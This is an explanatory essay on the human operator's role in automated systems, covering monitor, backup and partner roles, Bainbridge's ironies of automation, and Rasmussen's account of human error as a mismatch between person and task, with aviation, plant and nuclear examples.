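# The human's role in automated systems: monitor, backup or partner, and human error as a mismatch between person and task

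## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do by hand or by judgement. It seldom removes people altogether. Power stations, airliners and chemical plants that run largely by themselves still have somebody responsible for them. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call that person the operator. In slides for an advisory committee, the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, said that autonomy changes people's roles without removing the people.

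An operator who runs a boiler by hand reads the temperature, opens a valve a little, and repeats this all day. The work is tedious, but the operator learns something about how the boiler is behaving from every adjustment. When a computer controls the valve, the operator watches a screen on which little happens during most shifts, and months may pass without anyone touching the hand valve. If a sensor then fails, the operator has to use that valve quickly and correctly on a boiler that is already in trouble.

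Engineers know the control-room problem from the nuclear and chemical industries, where an operator does very little most of the time and then suddenly has to act. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, expect people who supervise unmanned aircraft to face the same problem, which would make their work more like a plant operator's than a pilot's. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, described a similar pressure on air traffic controllers, who have traditionally watched and directed aircraft continuously. Under the newer arrangement, software would look for possible collisions and call the controller to the screen only when it found one. Sheridan doubted that the controller would have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do and get a message to the aircraft.

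Even a small design change can turn a person's task from doing into checking. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that overdosed several patients, originally entered the treatment settings twice, once beside the patient and once at a console. After they complained about the duplication, a revised design replaced the second entry with a check, in which the console displayed the first set of entries and the operator only had to press the return key to confirm each one. According to Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, operators soon got used to pressing the key the required number of times without looking closely at the numbers.

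Controls that operators rarely touch still matter. According to the FAA, more than 60% of the accidents between 1996 and 2009 that involved an aircraft's flight path included an error in flying by hand. Manual flying was therefore still part of a pilot's job in those years. The figure doesn't measure how many of the pilots were out of practice, and pilots made such errors long before autopilots existed.

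### Supervisory control and the degree of automation

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a machine controls the process and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. The term is most closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of his early work concerned teleoperators, machines such as undersea vehicles and robot arms that a person operates from a distance. Brooks and Sheridan describe one, called SUPERMAN, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it carried out the well-defined subtasks.

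Writers on aviation often use the image of a loop to distinguish supervising automation from manual control. Immanuel Barshi describes a person who directly controls a machine as "in the loop" and a person who supervises automation without direct control as "on the loop". An operator who lacks current knowledge of a process because they have not been controlling it is out of the loop.

Supervision comes in degrees. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. Most later writers start from the ten-step scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sheridan later published a version with nine steps. On the scale's lower steps, the computer lists ways of doing the task, then ranks them, then recommends one. At step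 five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at step six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. On the higher steps the computer acts first, and the steps differ only in whether it reports afterwards.

The seemingly small change from step five to step six reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the operator falls asleep at step five, the work waits, but at step six it continues as if the operator had approved everything.

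A single scale cannot properly describe a machine that does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A car's satellite navigation, for example, gathers traffic data, works out the routes and recommends one, but the driver does all the steering.

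The degree of automation can also change during use. Human factors specialists call automation adaptable if the operator changes the setting, and adaptive if the system changes its own behaviour in response to something it measures, such as speed or traffic density. Sheridan saw the appeal of a machine that takes over when its operator has too much to do, but he pointed out that nobody had a quick and reliable way to measure workload. He read the research as favouring a level somewhere between full automation and full human control, which leaves designers a wide range to choose from.

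### Monitor, backup and partner

A system's position on a scale of automation describes how much of the work the machine does, but not what the person is there to do. Much of the later discussion of that question follows the answer in *Safeware* (1995) by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who turned to the safety of software-controlled systems. Her chapter on the role of humans in automated systems treats the human as monitor, backup and partner. In her later book, she summarises these as the three choices a designer has once people no longer control the process directly.

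A monitor watches an automated system to notice when it goes wrong. An attendant at self-service checkouts is a monitor for most of the day. The machines scan and charge, and the attendant looks for any that have charged for the wrong item. A designer who relies on a monitor assumes that the person will keep paying attention through long stretches when nothing happens, knows what correct operation looks like, and can detect errors without relying on the machine's own status reports.

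A backup takes control when the automated system fails or reaches its limits. The Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017) gives the example of a pilot cruising at 30,000 feet on autopilot, ready to take over if air traffic control needs a quick right turn. This switch from automatic to human control is called the takeover. The designer assumes that at the takeover the person knows the state of the process, can still do the job by hand, and will have enough time to start.

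People can also end up in this role without anyone assigning it to them. Slides by Sumwalt, of the US National Transportation Safety Board, use the phrase "primary/backup inversion" for operators who come to rely totally on automation and stop monitoring or controlling. The automation then does the job it was meant to help them with, and they become its backup.

A partner shares control or decisions with the automated system during normal work. In a simple partnership, a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed. The designer assumes that the driver always knows which parts of the driving are automated, and that the driver's actions will not conflict with the system's. Someone also has to decide in advance whether the person or the system has final control when they do conflict. Leveson treats this as a basic question for any shared design, and mentions pilots who lost track of whether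 they or the automation had control and found themselves working against it.

Leveson thinks people make poor monitors and poor backups. In 2011 she thought that, for the time being, people would have to control safety-critical processes directly or share control with automation. She called the right division of tasks between people and automation an unsolved problem.

One person may be a partner, monitor and backup within an hour. An airline pilot programs the descent together with the flight computer, watches the computer fly it, and takes the controls if something fails. The roles also depend on one another. McBride, Rogers and Fisk write in *Understanding human management of automation errors* that when automation errs, people have to detect the error, understand it and correct it. They detect it as monitors and correct it as backups, and may have only seconds in between to understand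 it.

Alexander and colleagues make finer distinctions, counting seven roles that include people who maintain an autonomous vehicle, people who retrieve it when it breaks down, and people who only share the road or the sky with it and need to predict what it will do. They also point out that law and politics often require one person to be in charge and, by default, responsible for whatever happens, which is a reason for keeping an operator that has little to do with skill. An operator kept for that reason may still appear in the safety analysis as the person who will step in. Alexander and colleagues insist that anyone who relies on a person in this way must argue that the person will do it reliably, and they find that this argument is often missing from discussions of autonomous systems.

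### The Fitts list and the leftover tasks

The best-known method for deciding which tasks to give to people dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about the design of a better air traffic control system, listed what men are better at and what machines are better at. Engineers call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA. Fitts listed people as better at noticing patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as faster, stronger and better at routine repetition and calculation. To apply the list, a designer breaks a job into tasks and gives each one to the person or machine that does it better.

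Assigning each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, might work for a fixed set of separate tasks, but machines have improved a great deal since Fitts's 1951 list and people have not. Sheridan considers the list well out of date, because sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the things Fitts credited to people. Each time a machine takes over a task, the operator loses one, and nothing in the method prompts anyone to ask whether the remaining tasks add up to a job that a person can do well. The operator ends up with what the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", those the designer could not think how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over from it, so a designer can make the operator a monitor or a backup without deliberately choosing that role.

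The list also implies that a task can be removed without affecting the others. Leveson gives a counterexample from the cockpit, where automation can require a lot of typing during the approach to an airport. Pilots are already busy then, and the typing draws their eyes down to the keyboard when they should be looking out for nearby traffic. Fitts could not have put this typing on either side of his list, because dividing the work between pilots and automation created it.

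Comparing people with machines is still useful. A designer should know, for example, that a computer will hold a temperature more steadily than a tired person will. But the comparison cannot supply a coherent role for the person. The matter was still open sixty-seven years after Fitts, when the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop session on unmanned aircraft, described the allocation of roles between humans and computers as "a major issue".

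### Testing the assumptions

The roles of monitor, backup and partner each rest on assumptions about people that may fail. The vigilance decrement, a decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch, most directly affects the monitor. A backup relies on a mental model, an internal picture of how a process works and what state it is in, to predict what the process will do next. If that model is out of date, the backup may take over promptly but do the wrong thing. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can lead a partner to approve whatever the machine proposes. When an operator fails in one of these ways, many designers prefer to call it a human-task mismatch, a poor fit between the task and the person, rather than human error.

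Theory can explain why a role should suit people badly and where trouble is likely, but only evidence can show how often people fail in this way and how badly. To measure this, psychologists have given volunteers simple automated tasks with planted faults to find. These experiments are good at establishing causes because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. They are weaker at showing whether people who spend an hour on an unfamiliar task, with nothing at stake, behave like operators who have spent years in a control room.

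Simulators give pilots and drivers realistic equipment, and let researchers time a takeover to the second or stop the run to ask what the operator thinks the automation is doing. But participants know they are in a simulator and probably expect something to go wrong. Trials of joint work examine partnership by comparing how well a person and a machine perform together with how well each performs alone. A good result for one task and machine may not carry over to others.

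Accident investigations examine real operators and real consequences, often in minute detail. But they start from failures and omit the flights on which a pilot noticed a fault and dealt with it, so they can show how a role breaks down but not how often. Field studies of people who oversee AI systems cover the ordinary work that accident reports leave out, but the researcher seldom controls the conditions and in many cases cannot be sure what the right decision would have been.

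## Theory: why watching and taking over suit people badly

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published the best-known argument against relying on people as monitors and backups. *Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. The paper opens with the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

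Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient, and therefore want to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and she thought these could cause much of a plant's trouble. She had no figures, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret. Operators still get the tasks that designers cannot automate, so designers depend on people they distrust in situations that nobody could specify in advance.

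The distrust may itself be a mistake. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that people's variable performance, which engineers tend to treat as a defect, makes up for gaps in the engineers' designs. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams adapting to a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only if technicians first labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window. They did this before every operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen. A designer who counts only operators' errors will miss this work.

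### What a takeover requires

A human backup needs manual skill. Experienced operators move a process from one level to another smoothly and with few adjustments, because they know how large each adjustment should be and when to make it. Beginners have to wait and see what each adjustment did, so they overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. Bainbridge thought that people lose the experienced operator's judgement when they stop using it, so a former expert who has spent months watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner.

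This loss of skill matters more because takeovers usually come when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions. If the output starts to swing, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction is responsible, and each further correction adds to the work. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make them less skilled and busier.

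The operator also needs to know how the process behaves in general, to devise a response to a situation that no manual describes. Bainbridge argued that watching weakens this knowledge because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting and seeing the result. Trainees who learn it in a classroom, without suitable exercises, probably won't understand much of it or remember it for long. In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

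Besides general knowledge of the plant, the operator needs the part of a mental model that covers its current state, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists more of conclusions drawn from instrument readings than of the readings themselves, for example that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that a pump will have to stop before then. Building it takes time, so some manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A backup who has to act within a minute has no chance to do the same.

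Manual skill, usable knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the process all come from controlling it, which is the activity that automation takes away. Bainbridge described this as a paradox, because only someone who still does the old task can do the new one. To show how much skill matters to people, she cited an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This presumably broke the rules, but it also gave the operators the practice they needed to serve as a backup.

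### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Plants have traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Telling the operator to call a supervisor doesn't help much if the supervisor hasn't practised either.

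Even a perfectly attentive monitor would have trouble checking a computer's decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible. If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time to check it, and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, human judgement is also a poor test of which ones to accept.

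Bainbridge's conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A dispatcher who could not have drawn up a timetable for two hundred trains can still see that it puts two of them on the same track at 9.15. A boiler operator can see that the temperature is wrong without working out the correct valve setting. The conclusion holds where a person could check a decision only by making it again, or where people can notice a bad decision only when it is too late to reverse it.

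For operators who must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she proposed that it use methods and a pace they can follow, even where a method that is harder to follow would be more efficient. The owner gives up some of the performance that justified buying the computer, but otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement began.

### How automatic control hides a failure

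A good automatic controller can remove the signs that something is wrong by keeping the process steady. Suppose a controller holds the level of a tank constant by adding water as needed, up to 50 litres a minute. The tank springs a leak that grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. For the first 50 minutes, the controller replaces all the water that escapes and the level looks normal, although 1,250 litres have leaked by then.

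After minute 50 the leak is more than the controller can replace. The shortfall then grows by 1 litre a minute every minute, so after 20 minutes the total loss is 20 × 20 ÷ 2, or 200 litres. If the low-level alarm is set to sound at that loss, it sounds at minute 70, when the leak is already 70 litres a minute.

Without a controller, the same alarm would have sounded at minute 20, when the leak was 20 litres a minute. The operator would still have had the full reserve of 50 litres a minute, enough to refill the tank while looking for the hole. At minute 70, the controller is using all of that reserve. The tank is losing 20 litres a minute in both cases, so an operator looking only at the level gauge could not tell the two emergencies apart.

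A person working the valve by hand would have had to open it a little further every minute, and would probably have begun to wonder why. Bainbridge wanted the automatic system itself to watch for such unusual movements. In the example, an alarm triggered by more than 10 litres a minute of added water would sound at minute 10, an hour before the low-level alarm. This would work only if normal demand varied by less than that. Otherwise the alarm would sound every day and operators would learn to ignore it. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The Fitts list includes gradual decline under strain among people's strengths, but a machine that declines gradually is harder to monitor.

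Autopilots have masked problems like the hidden leak on real flights. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, quotes a captain's report of a flight at 35,000 feet on which a crew member noticed the fuel level falling in a tank that was not supposed to be supplying the engines. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window and, while he was away, saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. A large fuel leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the difference without alerting the crew. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 compensated for a slow loss of engine power until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

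Norman concluded that the trouble in these cases came from missing feedback rather than from automation itself. He asked his readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have been just as uninvolved in the flying, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct the aircraft more and more. Norman also cited a 1979 crash in which automation played no part. The first officer failed to realise that his captain was incapacitated during the landing, partly because the captain hardly ever answered him anyway.

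Better feedback would solve some of the problems Bainbridge described. An autopilot that commented on the flight would keep the crew's picture of the aircraft current and warn them earlier, but it would not give them practice in flying by hand. It is also difficult to build. Norman thought that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one particular problem, such as a growing imbalance, but that nobody yet knew how to make it comment usefully on whatever came up. Displaying the information may not be enough. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the turned control wheel even though he had read the original report. That was a single run, and Norman called for a proper experiment.

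### Remedies by the time available

A backup's options depend on how quickly a failure develops, so Bainbridge sorted her remedies by that speed. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, it should stop automatically. The difficult cases are those in which someone or something has to stabilise the process first, as with an aircraft in flight.

If a failure can do its damage within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Such a failure gives no warning, so even an operator who understood the state of the process perfectly couldn't react in time. Bainbridge gave the pressurised water reactor as an example. She thought the automatic response had to be reliable whatever it cost, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

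When a failure develops somewhat more slowly, an operator can use overlearned responses, which have been practised so often that they need little thought. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that they have covered every category. If a person cannot perform all the necessary actions in time, the machine should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest. It is reasonable to expect someone to work out what has happened and decide what to do only when the process can safely wait for several minutes.

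The choice of alarm can move a failure from one of these classes to another. If the pump in the leaking tank runs dry after another 100 litres are gone, the low-level alarm gives the operator about four and a half minutes, while an alarm on the added water would give more than an hour.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift to preserve their skill. If that idea was laughable at a particular plant, she wrote, they would need simulator practice instead. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to recognise faults that show in steady readings. Operators need a simulator that shows readings changing over time if they have to recognise a fault from those changes.

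No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, partly by simulating rare events that the trainer knew about and the trainees did not. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, so the operator has to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

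Giving operators more faults to find would be another way to keep them alert, but she warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because they would stop trusting it. Distrust can also add to their work. She mentioned a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

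Operators need practice in dealing with faults. They get it at no extra cost in a plant where alarms sound throughout the day, but they learn almost nothing about handling trouble in one that runs for a year without any. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony. Their good record also makes the expense hard to justify to whoever controls the budget.

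### What is logical and what is empirical

Parts of this argument need no experiment. A person must do any necessary task that the designer does not automate. An operator who takes over only when the machine fails will get little practice if it seldom fails. And people cannot check a decision by making it themselves if they are unable to make it.

The rest of the argument depends on how fast manual skill fades, how long an operator needs to rebuild a picture of the process and how soon attention flags. Bainbridge's evidence was uneven. She could cite Mackworth directly on attention, but for manual skill she cited studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators. These show that experienced operators control a process more smoothly, but not that experts who stop practising fall back to a beginner's level. Her claim that they do was a reasonable inference in 1983, and researchers have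 since measured this loss of skill in simulators.

Her argument also contradicts the assumption behind the Fitts list that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. Hollnagel and Dekker call this the substitution principle and say that she did not address it explicitly. The principle fails for controlling and watching, because operators learn what to watch for by controlling the process. But this means that the effect of automation on operators depends on the whole design. A plant could use some of the time that automation saves for simulator practice, and its operators might then handle a rare failure better than their predecessors did.

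### A worse backup in a safer system

Even if people are bad at watching automation and taking over from it, automation doesn't necessarily make a system more dangerous. Suppose an older automatic system fails once every 1,000 hours, and its well-practised operators miss 10% of the failures. In 100,000 hours it fails 100 times and the operators miss ten. A newer system fails only once in 100,000 hours, but its operators are so out of practice that they miss 90% of failures, an average of 0.9 over the same period. The newer system's operators are nine times as likely to miss a failure, but it has about one-eleventh as many missed failures.

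The result holds even if the operators lose all their skill. If they missed every failure, the newer system would still have one missed failure per 100,000 hours, compared with ten for the older one. Any replacement that failed less than once in 10,000 hours would have fewer missed failures than the older system, however bad its operators became.

The comparison could be wrong for several reasons. It treats every missed failure as equally harmful, but engineers tend to eliminate familiar failures first, and those that remain may be stranger and more damaging. It also assumes that the failure rate is known, which is hard to establish when 100,000 hours is more than eleven years of continuous running. Finally, it leaves out the errors people make when using automation that is working correctly, such as entering the wrong setting.

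False alarms also matter. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines the person's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms with the prior probability of a failure and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. When failures are very rare, false alarms can dominate the result. An operator of the newer system who took over without cause once in 10,000 hours would do so ten times for every real failure.

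The arithmetic is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that automation can expand the problems with the operator, since she did not claim that automated plants have more accidents. But it complicates her conclusion about training. In the newer system, retraining that cut the share of missed failures from 90% to 10% would prevent 0.8 missed failures per 100,000 hours. The same improvement in a system as unreliable as the older one would prevent 80. Operators of very reliable automation may need the most training to stay competent, but each hour of that training prevents less harm. It may still be well worth the money in an airliner, where one missed failure can kill hundreds of people, but probably not in a bottling plant.

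### Strauch's assessment in 2017

Strauch's review, *Ironies of Automation*, takes its main title from Bainbridge's paper and compares her predictions with accidents from the following decades. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and had taken part in several of the investigations. He judged that the problems were unresolved and that operators still struggled to take over from a system they did not understand, to keep watch for hours and to work out what alarms meant.

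The closest match is an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence the resulting alarms. They handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the second mate switched to manual steering, as mariners learn to do, and set off a series of growing swings that injured 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted that a person taking over might start this kind of oscillation. But the second mate's main handicap was not knowing about the settings, so the accident supports her point about needing an up-to-date picture better than her point about fading manual skill.

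Her remark that a supervisor may be no better prepared than the operator also fits a 2010 accident. After an oil pipeline burst in Michigan, controllers in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in accepted the wrong diagnosis. Some companies had not followed her remedies either. One airline whose aircraft crashed in 2013 had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and had discouraged even occasional flying by hand.

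Strauch added other ironies. Automation can conceal a lack of skill that was there from the start. The captain of a commuter aircraft that crashed in Ohio in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests on his first attempt at each, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Designers also provide more functions than operators can learn in the training that companies pay for, so a person can be fully qualified on a system without understanding all of it. Publicizing an error doesn't reliably stop others from repeating it. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews failed to monitor their speed on the approach to landing because they believed the automatic throttle was controlling it.

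Strauch based his conclusion on accidents he chose to illustrate her points, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, had reached a similar conclusion from case studies in three fields. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Strauch did not expect the ironies to be resolved. Developers can't credibly promise a system with no hidden faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding that a person be available, and that person will have the weaknesses Bainbridge described. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the phrase "Oversight degrades the overseer" in extending the same reasoning to people who supervise AI agents.

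Strauch also reported that accidents had become rarer in air transport, chemical refining and nuclear power. When Bainbridge's paper appeared, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. By the time of his review, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, along with devices that warn pilots of high ground and approaching aircraft. These devices do the monitoring, and the pilot responds. The decline in accidents fits the failure-rate arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether operators became worse backups in the meantime, because a large enough fall in failures would hide the change.

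## Theory: human error as a mismatch between person and task

Airline crews wrongly trusted their automatic throttles in 1984, 2009 and 2013. Either those crews were careless, or something about the work leads ordinary pilots into the same mistake. Psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces had to choose between similar explanations in the 1940s, and their answer still influences how designers think about error.

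### Two identical levers

The Boeing B-17 bomber crash-landed unusually often. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes how Alphonse Chapanis found out why. Chapanis, who had joined the Army Air Forces' medical laboratory in 1942 as its first psychologist, saw that the landing gear had the same kind of control as the flaps, the hinged panels that help a wing lift at low speed, and that the two controls were next to each other. Pilots used one after the other while landing, when they were busiest, and some retracted the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

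Paul Fitts, who later drew up the list of what people and machines do best, built on this work with Richard Jones. In 1947 they analysed 460 "pilot-error" experiences, keeping the phrase in quotation marks. They reported that practically all pilots, however experienced or skilled, sometimes made mistakes with cockpit controls. They thought designers could make these mistakes much rarer by shaping and placing the controls to suit people. Read and colleagues say this work made the errors virtually disappear, but they give no counts, and training and aircraft were also changing in those years.

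Removing the pilots who make a mistake prevents future cases only if some pilots are more prone to it than others. Suppose 1,000 pilots move the wrong lever 50 times in a year. If ten careless pilots cause almost every case, grounding them nearly solves the problem. If every pilot has the same 5% chance of doing it once, the air force can ground all 50 offenders, hire 50 replacements, and still expect about 50 cases the following year.

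The pilots' reports suggest the latter situation. They don't show that all pilots were equally prone to the mistake, because "sometimes" could mean once a year or once a week. Better selection might therefore still have helped a little, but a shaped lever helps every pilot who touches it, including future recruits.

Astronomers ran into the same problem in the 1790s, when the head of the Greenwich observatory dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's timings of stars differed from his own. Observers had to watch a star cross a hairline in the telescope while listening to a pendulum clock. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, dismissing Kinnebrook did not address what made the task difficult, and progress came from redesigning the instruments and the task.

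The error behind the crash landings was a human-task mismatch, because busy pilots had to distinguish two levers with identical handles without looking. It would be odd to blame the levers alone, since a pilot with time to look could tell them apart, and the pilots alone didn't cause the crashes either.

### Rasmussen's definition

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, turned this idea into a general theory while studying the operators of nuclear and other industrial plants. His *Human errors* (1982) set out a classification of errors that became a standard reference. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, define human errors as "instances of man-machine misfits", in which a person's performance varies by more than the task allows.

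Later writers usually report that the 1982 paper also sorted mismatches by how often they occur. On that account, a mismatch that keeps recurring is a design error. An occasional mismatch is a human error if variation in the person's performance caused it, and a system failure if variation in the equipment's performance did. By this rule, the B-17 levers were a design error, while a pilot who knocks a well-made lever with an elbow once in a career has made a human error.

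The rule sets no threshold for "often". If a slip happens once in 10,000 landings, most pilots will never make it, but an airline with 10,000 landings a week will see it about once a week. A pilot and the airline's safety office could therefore both apply the rule correctly and reach opposite answers. The safety office is probably better placed to judge, because it can see the pattern and act on it.

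If error is defined by what the task can accept, the error rate can change even when the person does not. Suppose an operator sets a dial by hand, and the settings scatter around the target in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the process tolerates 3 units either way, about one setting in 370 is an error. If an engineer then tightens the tolerance to 1 unit, about one in three is. The error rate has risen about a hundredfold although the operator's hand is as steady as before, and to a manager who reads only the error log, the operator will seem to have become far less competent.

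Leplat and Rasmussen add that people usually notice their inappropriate acts and correct them. A variation in performance becomes an error only in an environment that doesn't allow immediate correction, which they call "unkind". If the operator with the tight tolerance can see the effect of each setting, and fixes nine out of ten bad ones before they matter, the error rate falls from one in three to one in thirty. A designer can therefore reduce errors by making mistakes visible and reversible, without making operators more accurate.

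Treating human error as a mismatch between person and task complicates any attempt to measure how error-prone people are. *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions* (Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues, 1981) describes a scheme for nuclear plants in which analysts should separate spontaneous errors from normal reactions to outside events. Two technicians may both leave out a step, one because he forgot it and the other because the control room telephoned halfway through. If a log records both simply as omissions, readers can't tell that a ban on telephone calls would have helped only the second technician.

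Rasmussen and colleagues also wanted to know how many opportunities there had been for each kind of error, since ten omissions in a hundred repairs is a far higher rate than ten in a million. If an outside event had triggered the error, they thought the rate would apply only to work very similar to that at the original plant. They warned that without such categories designers would keep making piecemeal fixes after spectacular misfits, and gave the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example.

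### Skills, rules and knowledge

A mismatch can arise in different ways, depending on how much thought a person gives to an action. Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour. In skill-based behaviour, a practised person acts with almost no conscious attention, as most drivers do when changing gear. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a situation and applies a rule or procedure that has worked for it before. In knowledge-based behaviour, no known rule fits the situation, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the process works.

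The level depends on the person as well as the task. In *Notes on human performance analysis*, Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981) point out that one person may have to plan an activity carefully while another does it by habit. They provide a flow chart for working out how an operator went wrong. Its categories had covered most cases in a preliminary analysis of 200 event reports from American nuclear plants.

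One skill-based error on their chart is "stereotype take-over", in which a well-practised routine interferes with a similar action. For example, an operator who always starts a pump after opening a certain valve may start it even when instructed to leave it off.

A typical rule-based error is to respond to a familiar sign while ignoring the rest of the evidence. Suppose a falling tank level has nearly always meant a blocked inlet. An operator who sees the level fall may go straight to the inlet, even though another gauge shows that water is flowing in normally. With normal inflow, the falling level must mean that the tank is leaking.

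In knowledge-based work, the operator may reason well but overlook a side effect. An operator dealing with an unfamiliar leak might correctly work out that closing a pipe will stop it, but forget that the same pipe cools a pump in the next room.

Each of these errors needs a different remedy. Telling skilled people to be careful does little good, because they carry out the routine without deliberating. Leplat and Rasmussen recommend changing the work situation instead. A lever shaped so that the pilot can recognize it by touch does this. Displaying the level and the inflow side by side would help with the blocked-inlet mistake, and a diagram of everything the pipe cools would help with the forgotten pump. In *Coping with human errors through system design* (1989), Rasmussen and Kim Vicente later proposed that a single display should support all three levels, and they considered how much opportunity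 it left the operator to recover from an error.

The classification is more reliable for simple slips than for emergencies. Analysts cannot directly observe which level a person was working at, so they have to infer it from the task and the visible result. Hollnagel and colleagues put nearly all faulty reasoning in unfamiliar situations into one category, inadequate consideration of conditions or side effects, and hoped that simulator studies would let them divide it. When they had only a routine report, they normally classified just the operator's first wrong decision, because later decisions depended on the situation it had created and the reports contained too little information about that situation. The theory is therefore least developed for the hardest work that automation leaves to people, since a backup who takes over a failing plant works mainly in unfamiliar and changing situations.

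### Three versions of the same plant

An operator needs a mental model to reason about an unfamiliar fault, and can reason correctly from a wrong model. Leveson explains how this happens by comparing the designer's model of a system, the operator's model and the actual system.

The designer's model describes an ideal or average plant that nobody has built yet. The real plant differs from this model as soon as it opens, because manufactured parts vary and builders make changes. The plant then changes further as it wears out and people modify it. Operators learn something close to the designer's model in training, then revise it as they gain experience of the real plant. After a few years they may know things about the plant that the designer doesn't, and may have forgotten or never learned things that the designer takes for granted.

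Suppose a designer specifies a pump that delivers 100 litres a minute, and the manual gives 20 minutes as the time to fill a 2,000-litre tank. After years of wear the pump delivers only 80 litres a minute, and the operator has learned to come back after 25 minutes, which is now the correct time. One night a maintenance crew installs a new pump and doesn't tell anyone. The next morning the operator comes back after 25 minutes as usual, and 500 litres have spilled onto the floor. An investigator relying on the manual could easily conclude that the operator had ignored the filling time, when in fact the operator had used the time that was correct for the old pump.

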